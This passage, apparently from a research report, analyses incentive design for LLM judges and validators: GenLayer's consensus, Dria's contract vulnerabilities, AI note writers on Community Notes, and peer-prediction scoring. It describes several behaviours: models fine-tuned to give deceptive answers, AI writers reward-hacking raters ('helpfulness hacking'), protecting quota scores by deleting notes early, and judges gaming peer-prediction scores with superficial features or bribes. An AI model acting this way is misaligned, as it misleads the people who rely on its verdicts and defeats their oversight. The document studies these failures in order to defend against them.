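GenLayer is a blockchain project for contracts that depend on a judgment, such as whether a hurricane hit Florida last week or whether a grant proposal fits an organisation's mission. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes a procedure in which the network selects five validators at random, each running a language model, and makes one the leader. The leader proposes a result. The others work out their own answers and vote on whether the leader's result is equivalent to theirs. The contract's developer decides what counts as equivalent. For hurricane insurance, two answers might match if both confirm the hurricane and roughly agree on its category and location. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result. Otherwise, a new leader proposes one.

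Each validator produces its own answer before comparing answers, which is similar to the commit-first judging that Gozel tested, so validators should be less likely to accept an answer just because it sounds plausible. They also keep their votes encrypted until everyone has voted, which makes copying harder.

GenLayer justifies majority voting with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups of independent voters who are each right more than half the time. The larger such a group is, the more likely its majority is to be right. With five independent validators that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

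10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%

If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, like any one of them. The table adds two cases and shows how the majority's accuracy changes as the panel grows.

| Validators | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
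| Each right 80% of the time, with identical errors | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Each right 80% of the time; one question in ten fools all of them, and other errors are independent | 89.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Each right 40% of the time on a misleading question, with independent errors | 31.7% | 24.7% | 16.4% |

In the third case, no panel of any size can be right more than 90% of the time. That case is probably the most realistic of the four, since Zhou and Kohli both found that LLM judges from different families share many errors.

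GenLayer relies on validators running different models, but if a contract tells them to consult a particular web page and an attacker edits that page, all five will read the false information. Choosing validators at random doesn't prevent this.

Anyone can post a bond to appeal a result before it becomes final. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader proposes a result and the old and new validators vote on it together. Further appeals double the panel until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The person who appealed gets a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails.

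The value of an appeal depends on why the first panel was wrong. Suppose the panel grows from 5 to 11 and the original members vote as before. If validators err independently and are right 80% of the time, an appeal corrects 87% of wrong verdicts. It corrects only 11% on misleading questions where validators are right 40% of the time. Leaving aside the reward, someone who would lose 100 from a wrong verdict and must risk a bond of 50 should appeal only if the chance of success is above one third. People with a valid complaint therefore have little reason to appeal on misleading questions, where the first panel is wrong most often.

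### Penalties for lateness and the rules on stake

A GenLayer validator has to deposit at least 42,000 GEN tokens. GenLayer's page on slashing lists two reasons for taking part of this deposit, which are missing the deadline for executing a transaction or the deadline in an appeal. It doesn't list being outvoted or overturned. GenLayer's page on staking also mentions validators that support "fraudulent transactions", but doesn't define the term. GenLayer's *Staking Contract Guide* adds that validators receive strikes for being offline and can be quarantined or banned.

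Unlike SIGIL, these rules don't penalize correct dissent, but they don't penalize careless voting either. A validator that always votes "agree" without running a model would meet every deadline. Encrypting votes doesn't prevent this, because the validator can expect most proposals to pass even if it can't see the other votes.

GenLayer also tries to limit the influence of large holders. A validator's chance of selection is proportional to

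(0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × delegated stake)^0.5

so doubling the stake raises it by only 41%. This works against an operator who keeps everything in one validator, but one address is allowed to create several. Imagine 90 validators with the minimum stake and an operator with ten times as much, all of it the operator's own. As a single validator, the operator has 3.4% of the total selection weight and at most one place on a panel. Divided into ten validators, the same tokens have 10% of the weight. They would fill at least three of the five places on about one panel in 150, enough to decide the verdict until someone appeals.

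It is too early to judge these rules from experience. GenLayer's roadmap lists three test networks, then final security audits, then the main network. When GenLayer published it, the second test network had not opened, and the developers were still working on penalties and rewards. They planned to use that network to learn how to treat honest, lazy and malicious validators. In June 2026, the *Staking Contract Guide* still referred operators to commands for staking on a test network.

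### A deposit that anyone could take back: Dria

In October 2024, the security platform CodeHawks ran a public review of Dria's contracts, with 21,000 USDC (a digital dollar) in prizes. Dria uses language models as oracles, which supply blockchain programs with outside information. Operators called generators answered a question, and validators scored the answers. Both had to deposit tokens before they could start.

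The contract calculated the mean and standard deviation of the validators' scores. It averaged the scores within one standard deviation of the mean and paid a fee to the validators who had given them. If four validators give 7, 8, 8 and 2, the mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so the contract accepts scores from about 3.8 to 8.7. The final score is 7.7, and the validator who gave 2 goes unpaid. If three colluding validators give a bad answer 10 and an honest one gives it 3, the accepted range starts at 5.2. The contract then pays the colluders but not the honest validator, and the bad answer receives a perfect score.

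The worst that could happen to a validator was not being paid a fee. CodeHawks' *Missing Slashing Mechanism for Malicious Oracle Validators* points out that the contract had no function for confiscating a deposit and kept no record of past performance. It also let operators withdraw at any time. CodeHawks' *No Slashing Mechanism Allows Malicious Oracles to Exit Without Consequences* describes an attacker who submits a false answer from one account, approves it from another, withdraws both deposits and keeps the fees. Each answer required solving a computational puzzle, but this only meant that submitting large numbers of answers took a lot of computation.

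Immediate withdrawal also let an attacker register one account, do a task, withdraw, and use the same tokens to register the next. CodeHawks' *Instant Oracle Registration and Deregistration Vulnerable to Sybil Attacks* (2024) notes that a single minimum deposit was enough for any number of fake accounts.

The attacker didn't need to own the deposit. CodeHawks' *Vulnerability in Oracle Staking* (2024) explains how to borrow it with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. Lenders require no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the repayment fails. An attacker could borrow the deposit, register, submit a verdict, withdraw and repay the loan in a single transaction. Any withdrawal delay would stop this, because the attacker has to repay the loan before the transaction ends.

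Stopping someone who owns the tokens takes a longer withdrawal delay. A penalty can deter a false verdict only if evidence arrives while the deposit is still there, so deterrence depends on the chance of detection before withdrawal. Suppose an operator gains 10 from a false verdict and keeps it even if caught, and half of all undiscovered false verdicts are discovered in each 30-day period. The table gives the stake needed to deter an operator who starts to withdraw immediately after giving a false verdict.

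| Withdrawal delay | Chance of detection in time | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No stake is enough |
| 1 day | 2% | 438 |
| 7 days | 15% | 67 |
| 21 days | 38% | 26 |
| 90 days | 88% | 11 |

A longer delay therefore allows smaller deposits, but honest operators wait longer for their money when they leave. The right length depends on how quickly errors are discovered. GenLayer's seven-day delay may be long enough for appeals, but not for evidence that takes months to appear, as it did with the TrojanPony skills.

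CodeHawks' reviewers recommended that Dria add slashing and a withdrawal delay of 7 or 21 days. Their sample code for the 21-day version counts the delay from the validator's last slash, so a validator who has never been slashed can still lie once and withdraw immediately, before anyone notices. To prevent this, the delay has to start when the validator asks to withdraw, and the deposit has to remain open to slashing until the delay ends.

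The review's lead judge accepted the reports on missing slashing as valid, medium-severity findings and filed them under the lack of an oracle whitelist. CodeHawks' published findings don't record whether Dria later changed the contract. A whitelist would keep out strangers with borrowed deposits, but an approved validator could still give false scores and withdraw its full stake.

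## Automated fact-checkers rated by people: AI note writers on Community Notes

Bittensor, GenLayer and Dria require deposits or stakes from the people who run evaluators. On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, an automated evaluator can lose only its permission to work. Contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note beneath the post if raters who usually disagree find the note helpful.

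X started Community Notes as a pilot in January 2021 and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. An AI writer is a program that decides whether a post is misleading and, if so, explains why and links to a source, as X requires. Only people can rate its notes, whereas an evaluator in Proof of Quality earns trust by agreeing with other machines. The rating form tells people that an AI wrote the note.

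### How a writer earns its quota

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the team that runs the system, describe its rules as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. An operator registers an account with a verified email address and phone number, and the operator's program writes practice notes that nobody rates. X then checks the latest 50 automatically. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion also predicts whether raters will feel that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of previously accepted notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

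This test isn't hard for a program that can write several drafts, because developers can look up a draft's ClaimOpinion score before submitting it. If 15% of a writer's drafts clear the higher bar, at least one of three will clear it 39% of the time. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 later published notes and only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Most of the others gave up before writing 50 notes or passed but never published.

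After admission, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is

(accepted − rejected) / (accepted + rejected + undecided)

X calculates this over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Accepted minus rejected notes per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
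| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can therefore have twenty times the effect, although it can't write more than five times its recent daily average. A good record also gives it more posts to choose from. Beginners see about 430 posts a day, all of which several users have requested a note for. The best writers see about 24,000, including posts that someone has merely asked X's chatbot Grok to check. They can also see the ratings of their own notes as they come in.

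Repeated rejections immediately lower a writer's daily limit. A writer may publish only five notes a day if raters rejected three of the last five notes on which they reached a verdict, and only two a day if they rejected eight of the last ten. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, X announced in July 2025 that AI writers could "gain and lose capabilities over time". Under the published formula, though, a writer never completely loses the ability to publish notes.

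A good AI writer rarely triggers the three-in-five rule by chance. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that raters rejected 11% of the AI notes that received a verdict in data up to March 2026. If verdicts are independent, a writer with that rejection rate will have at least three rejections among its last five verdicts about 1% of the time. For an AI writer with the average human writer's rejection rate of 31.5%, the figure is 18%.

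One weakness of the formula is that a writer can protect its hit rate by deleting notes before raters reject them. A rejected note subtracts one from the numerator, whereas a note deleted in time counts only towards the total. A writer with 20 accepted and 10 rejected notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can write 50 notes a day. If it had deleted those ten before raters rejected them, its hit rate would be 20% and its limit 500. X has good reason to allow early deletion, because it saves raters' time, but the hit rate then partly measures how closely a writer watches its ratings.

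The other weakness is how easy it is to start over with a new account. Opening one requires little more than a phone number and 50 practice notes, and a new account may at first publish ten notes a day, five times as many as an account with the worst record.

### What is left after the raters' viewpoints

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model that X fits to these ratings. It predicts each rating as

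μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two *f* terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the model estimates from patterns of agreement. In practice, left-leaning raters get negative values and right-leaning raters positive ones. The note's score is *i*(note), the helpfulness left over after the other terms have explained as much as they can.

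Suppose μ + *i*(rater) is 0.2 for everyone, and each rater is at either −1 or +1. The table shows two notes for which 80% of the raters are left-leaning.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average of all ratings | *f*(note) | *i*(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

For note B, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.80 on the left and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.10 on the right. B has the higher plain average, but much of its support comes from raters who share its viewpoint.

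According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must currently score at least 0.40, have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks to be published. Of notes A and B, only A would qualify. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

The scores in the table assume plenty of ratings. With few, the core model pulls a note's score towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's *k* ratings are on average *r* higher than the other terms predict, its score is

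*r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Note A, with *r* = 0.45, scores 0.24 after 10 ratings and 0.38 after 50, and it needs 72 to reach the threshold. A note that everyone in this example rates as helpful has *r* = 0.8 and needs nine ratings, which fits Miller and colleagues' observation that acceptance takes about ten in practice.

Laprevotte points out that a positive rating can lower a note's score. If a generous rater who usually gives 0.7 gives a note 1, the rating adds only 0.3 to the total but raises *k* by one, so a note that was exactly at 0.40 drops below it.

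### How AI notes compare with people's

AI writers became the main source of visible notes in less than a year. Columbia Journalism Review reported soon after the launch that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them. Miller and colleagues' team runs what is now the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. It uses several accounts, so some of the eight contributors Indicator counted may belong to it.

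*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also compares acceptance rates. The table shows its figures beside those from the two studies above.

| Period and source | AI share of all notes | AI share of accepted notes | AI notes accepted | Human notes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026, R Street Institute | 7.4% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
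| February to May 2026, De and colleagues | – | – | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| June 2026, Community Writer only, Miller and colleagues | 41% | 52% | – | – |

The higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that the AI notes are better, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, reduced this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. 13% of the AI notes were accepted, compared with 18% of the human notes.

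But the AI notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score under the formula above. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18. Moderate raters liked the AI notes best. In Li and Bakker's statistical model, the AI's advantage disappears at a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left.

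AI notes now appear sooner than they used to. In Li and Bakker's test, people had written two thirds of their notes before the AI wrote its note on the same post. By June 2026, the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up. Raters take about the same time to reach a verdict on a submitted note whether an AI or a person wrote it. The R Street Institute found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By early 2026, the median for both had fallen to about 5 hours.

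None of these studies checked the AI notes against the facts. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. The closest comparison comes from the reasons raters gave for criticizing notes. In Li and Bakker's data, these critical ratings called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI cited somewhat more reliable sources. The complaint that most set AI notes apart was that they were unnecessary, which appeared in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes. One AI note in the R Street Institute's sample correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

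### Writing for the raters

In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom work for X, proposed training AI writers on the community's ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft and combine the predictions into an expected *i*(note), which the writer would learn to maximise. Li and colleagues warn that this could produce "helpfulness hacking", meaning polished notes that raters like but that aren't true. The same drift towards plausible answers occurs with LLM judges.

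The rating model offers little protection here. It discounts support that comes from only one side, which works against partisan notes, but if both sides find a false note equally convincing, the model treats it exactly like note A. X also locks a note's status two weeks after its creation, so a writer keeps the credit for an accepted note that turns out to be wrong a month later.

X has already built the Community Writer, a system much like the one Li and colleagues described. One of its two language models learned from notes that people had found helpful. The system can generate three drafts from each model, keep the one with the best ClaimOpinion score, and use another model to predict whether raters will accept it. A further filter compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. All these steps select for raters' approval. Only one filter focuses on the evidence,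 by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a picture is old, for example, the source has to contain the same picture. Miller and colleagues measure the system's success by accepted notes, views and ratings used, so their results don't show how many false notes this filter stops.

Li and colleagues respond to the general worry by noting that people still decide which notes appear, though they think people will need help with this. They suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that the rater can judge an argument instead of checking everything alone. They would also reward notes that try something new, to keep writers from settling on one bland style.

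A writer can also mislead through its choice of posts. The model scores each note separately, so a program that accurately and politely corrected only one party's falsehoods could have an excellent record. This matters more when a few operators write half of the notes the public sees. Indicator criticises this concentration and says the bots' choice of topics and languages reflects how their owners set them up. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", pointing to the growing number of them on X. That growth is evidence that raters accept individual notes, but raters never vote on a writer's overall selection of posts.

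AI notes have not simply replaced human ones. The total number of accepted notes per day rose by 86% in the year after the launch. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with an accepted note had no AI-proposed note.

### Notes that too few people rate

Most notes never get a verdict. In the R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes remained undecided. Some had many ratings, but only from one side. Many lacked readers, and in June 2026 more than half of all undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

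The R Street Institute estimates that 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would be accepted if enough people rated them. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict, which seems optimistic. Miller and colleagues mention that contributors can ignore notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may be a mild form of rejection.

X's main response is to use fewer ratings. The quota forces writers to be selective, and the Community Writer predicts which posts are worth a note before writing one. It checks its ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June it produced 52% of accepted notes with 22% of all ratings. However, a few early ratings can lead it to delete a note that later raters might have accepted.

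"Collaborative notes", which involve people more closely, did worse. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted these notes and revised them in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% were accepted. Half had five raters or fewer, and ratings started from zero with each new version. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

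Laprevotte proposes changing the acceptance rule instead. A third of the notes that failed only on their score had good enough ratings but too few of them. Under the proposed rule, X would publish a note once the evidence from its raters was at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes X had already published. The rule has safeguards, including one against a single additional hostile rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it added 35,945 to those X had published.

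Laprevotte tested the quality of the added notes using ratings that X collects by showing notes to randomly chosen users, who are less likely to have sought out the topic. These users rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all notes X published. The ratings are a kind of spot check, though they still measure opinion.

Laprevotte's new rule would also make it harder for manipulators to block notes but easier for them to push notes through. At present, one established account can block 24.4% of the notes it targets, and five together can push through 4.0%. With the rule added, one account could block 5.6%, and five could push through 17.7%.

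## Scoring judges without an answer key: peer prediction and spot checks

AI writers on Community Notes build their track records from the ratings of thousands of people, but most automated judges aren't rated by that many people. A system can instead reward judges for agreeing with each other, as Proof of Quality does, but a judge can then earn more by guessing what the others will say than by reporting what it found.

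Suppose 90% of answers are good, and two judges each classify 80% of answers correctly. When the first judge finds an answer bad, the answer still has a 69% chance of being good, and the second judge has a 62% chance of calling it good. If matching reports earn money, the first judge earns more on average by reporting "good" despite its own finding.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

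Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays for a report according to how much it improves the prediction of another judge's report. One version uses the score

log P(other's report | this report) − log P(other's report)

If a judge's report raises the predicted probability of the other judge's actual report from 0.3 to 0.6, the first judge earns log(0.6/0.3) = log 2, or about 0.69 points. If it lowers that probability from 0.3 to 0.15, the first judge loses the same amount. An uninformative report leaves the prediction unchanged and earns nothing.

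In the example, the second judge has a 26% chance of calling a random answer bad. The chance rises to 38% if the first judge reports "bad" and falls to 22% if it reports "good". These probabilities give the following scores.

| First judge's report | Score if the second says "bad" | Score if the second says "good" | Average score when the first judge found the answer bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | +0.39 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
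| "Good" | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

The honest report now earns a higher score on average, even though the second judge will probably disagree with it. "Bad" is the rarer verdict, so a match on it earns many more points than a match on "good".

### A weak model that scores stronger ones

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this score to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, supplies probabilities but does not grade anything. It reads three earlier questions with the answers of two participants, called Alice and Bob in the prompt, and then a new question with Alice's answer. The software calculates the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, then repeats the calculation without Alice's answers. Alice's score is the difference in log-probability. Every participant takes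 both roles with every other, and the scores are averages over all pairs and experts.

The answers typically run to 300 to 1,000 words, and the reasoning they include largely determines the score. The method relies on an asymmetry between good and bad answers. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess how others will get it wrong, but those others can't easily work out the right solution.

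Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, so no participant gains by being the only one to distort its answer. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. In the honest equilibrium, the expected score equals the mutual information between two participants' answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can never increase this, but some distortions leave it unchanged. For example, if every participant swapped "true" and "false", and the expert knew, the scores would stay the same.

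This theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem drops the assumption but requires many participants and experts, drawn from the same population. Nobody can then gain more than ε by deviating, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + *A*/δ)

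Here *A* is the number of possible answers, *I* limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, and *L* limits how far beliefs can differ. With *I* = *L* = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, the number exceeds a million. The experiments used a handful of each, so this theory can't be used to support their results.

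For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with higher peer prediction scores. The questions came from 85 subjects. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest, which made the task easier.

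In tests without training, Qiu and colleagues instructed copies of the same model either to answer honestly or to deceive convincingly. Weaker experts were often better at distinguishing honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. The trend was similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. They explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, so it matters less whether the other participant's answer is honest. A weak expert depends on that answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score.

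The results are less encouraging for identifying correct answers. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the supervising model | Used as a peer prediction expert | Used as an ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
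| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The largest expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores. A capable judge is therefore better used to grade answers directly, and peer prediction is mainly for cases where every available judge is much weaker than the models it grades. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but averages by subject look better in some subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

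The size gap between expert and participant is an unreliable guide to choosing an expert. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the participant, a 1.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 77% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which reintroduces a little of the outside evidence the method was meant to avoid.

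They also tested what happens when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, however, a participant still gained on average by switching from deception to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. The theorems cover only participants who deviate alone, so they offer no guarantee against collusion.

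### Asking whether two answers share a source

The log score requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, need only an LLM's written reply. They show it two responses and ask whether these seem to come from the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs really do share a source, and the others are shuffled. The score is

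(share of real pairs it recognises) + (share of shuffled pairs it recognises) − 1

An LLM that recognises 90% of real pairs and 80% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. One that always answers "same source" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The score is a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and shuffled pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two groups.

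Total variation has a statistical advantage over the mutual information behind the log score. Mutual information has no upper limit for long texts, and Robertson and Koyejo prove that large values are nearly impossible to confirm without assumptions about how the texts are distributed. No method can reliably confirm more than about log(2*kN*²) nats from *N* pairs, where 1/*k* is part of the allowed chance of error. With *k* = 20, confirming 50 nats would take about 11 billion pairs. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the corresponding limit is 1 − 1/(2*kN*²), which is almost 1 even for small samples.

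They tested the score on ten collections of translations, summaries and scientific peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses to each text in about 30 ways, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. The same model then answered the same-source question and, for comparison, acted as an ordinary judge, picking the better of two responses. The same-source score clearly separated good from bad responses in all ten collections. The judge did so in nine when it could see the original text and in four when it couldn't.

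The averages for news summaries show what each method rewards.

| Type of summary | Same-source score | Judge with the article | Judge without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Written by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Adds a conspiracy theory | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Little effort | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Changes the facts | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

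The judge preferred invented conspiracies to the human summaries by a wide margin. The same-source score barely corrected this, because a summary can repeat many details from an article and still add a false story. In the peer reviews, the same-source score rated low-effort reviews and reviews that misreported results (both 0.89) above the real reviewers' reports (0.82). Robertson and Koyejo caution that the score measures shared information, not correctness, and advise against ranking anything by it alone.

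The tampering tests altered summaries of Reddit posts by flipping the case of every fifth letter, adding formatting tags, appending a fixed string or inserting short markers. They measured how often each method ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair with one bad summary, where guessing gives 0.5. The same-source score fell from 0.77 before tampering to between 0.71 and 0.76 after. The judge with access to the post scored 0.66 before and between 0.54 and 0.67 after. Without access, the judge was close to guessing throughout.

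But all four changes raised the average same-source score, by 0.03 to 0.11, so someone paid by the score might profit from them. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a participant that distorts its own information, not to one that adds material it expects others to add too. Robertson and Koyejo did not test the most obvious attack, cramming in as many details from the source as possible, useful or not.

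### When something easier than the truth pays better

Qiu and colleagues' theorems assume that each participant has one private answer, which it can report or distort. But a real judge can notice many things about an answer, and some take much less effort to assess than its quality. Alice Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this problem for students who grade each other's essays, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Every student can see at a glance how long an essay is or how many grammatical mistakes it has, and they will all see the same thing.

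The log score can reward judges more for agreeing on a superficial feature than for judging carefully. Suppose half of the answers are good and two careful judges are each right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of answers, and each earns an average of 0.07 points. If both instead report whether the answer is longer than the median, they always agree and each earns log 2 = 0.69 points, about ten times as much, without reading the answers. Training that rewards the score could lead judges to do this without any collusion, just as Zhou's training led to answers that merely looked plausible.

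Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it pays only according to the judges' reports and is designed without knowing how careful reports are distributed. If grading on some superficial feature produced exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful grading, the scheme would have to pay the same for both. Superficial grading takes less effort, so every judge would be better off if they all did it.

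Shared mistakes cause a related problem even when no judge is lazy. If several models learned the same misconception from similar training data, one model's wrong answer predicts another's very well, and peer prediction rewards it. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. On one set of questions the panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when given the correct answers. Better formulas for combining the same reports are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

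### How often to check

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. A trusted reviewer checks a random share *p* of the verdicts, and the judge's pay on those depends on whether it agrees with the reviewer. On all the others it gets a fixed amount, regardless of what it or anyone else reports. Careful work then pays if

*p* ≥ cost of careful work / (expected bonus from careful work − expected bonus from the best lazy strategy)

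where both bonuses are for a verdict that the reviewer checks.

A judge gains the bonus when its verdict matches the review of the same item, and loses it when its verdict on another item matches the review of an unrelated one. The deduction cancels the advantage of always giving the most common verdict.

Suppose half the items are good, the bonus is $1, careful work costs 3 cents per verdict, and a careful judge agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time. Verdicts on unrelated items match half the time, so the careful judge's expected bonus for a checked verdict is 90 − 50 = 40 cents. A lazy judge that goes by length and agrees with the reviewer 60% of the time expects 10 cents. The reviewer therefore has to check 3/(40 − 10) = 10% of the verdicts. This share depends heavily on how often the lazy judge agrees with the reviewer.

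| Lazy judge's agreement with the reviewer | Extra bonus for careful work | Share of verdicts to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 cents | 7.5% |
| 60% | 30 cents | 10% |
| 80% | 10 cents | 30% |
| 87% | 3 cents | 100% |

Above 87%, checking everything isn't enough at this bonus, although there is also less to gain from careful work. A larger bonus proportionally reduces the number of checks needed, so with a $5 bonus the reviewer needs to check only 2% in the second row.

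The correction for chance matches becomes important if 90% of items are good. A judge that approves everything then agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time, and a careful judge perhaps 95%. A plain bonus for matching would give the careful judge only 5 cents more, so the reviewer would have to check 60% of the verdicts. With the correction, approving everything earns nothing and careful work earns about 16 cents, so the reviewer needs to check only 19%.

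These rates are enough to deter laziness, but deterring bribes requires higher ones. Under the table's conditions, a judge that sells the opposite of its honest verdict reduces its chance of matching the reviewer from 90% to 10%. To deter a 20-cent bribe, the reviewer has to check 20/80 = 25% of the verdicts. This is the deterrence inequality with a lost bonus in place of a stake.

It seems natural to keep peer prediction for the verdicts that nobody checks, since it costs nothing extra. Gao and colleagues show that this makes things worse. Suppose each unchecked verdict earns $1 if it matches another judge's. Careful judges match each other 82% of the time, while lazy ones that all go by length always match. Judges as a group then prefer careful work only if

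0.40*p* + 0.82(1 − *p*) − 0.03 ≥ 0.10*p* + (1 − *p*)

and this requires checks on at least 44% of verdicts, compared with 10% when unchecked verdicts earn a fixed amount. The reviewer now has to outweigh the money that judges make by being lazy together. With fixed pay, what the others do doesn't affect a judge's income, so careful work is its best choice even if all the others are lazy.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fixed pay never needs more checks than any peer prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't require the distribution of reports. The log score for language models came later, but their general theorem applies whenever the lazy equilibrium exists and pays at least as well as the honest one before counting effort. The example with length meets both conditions.

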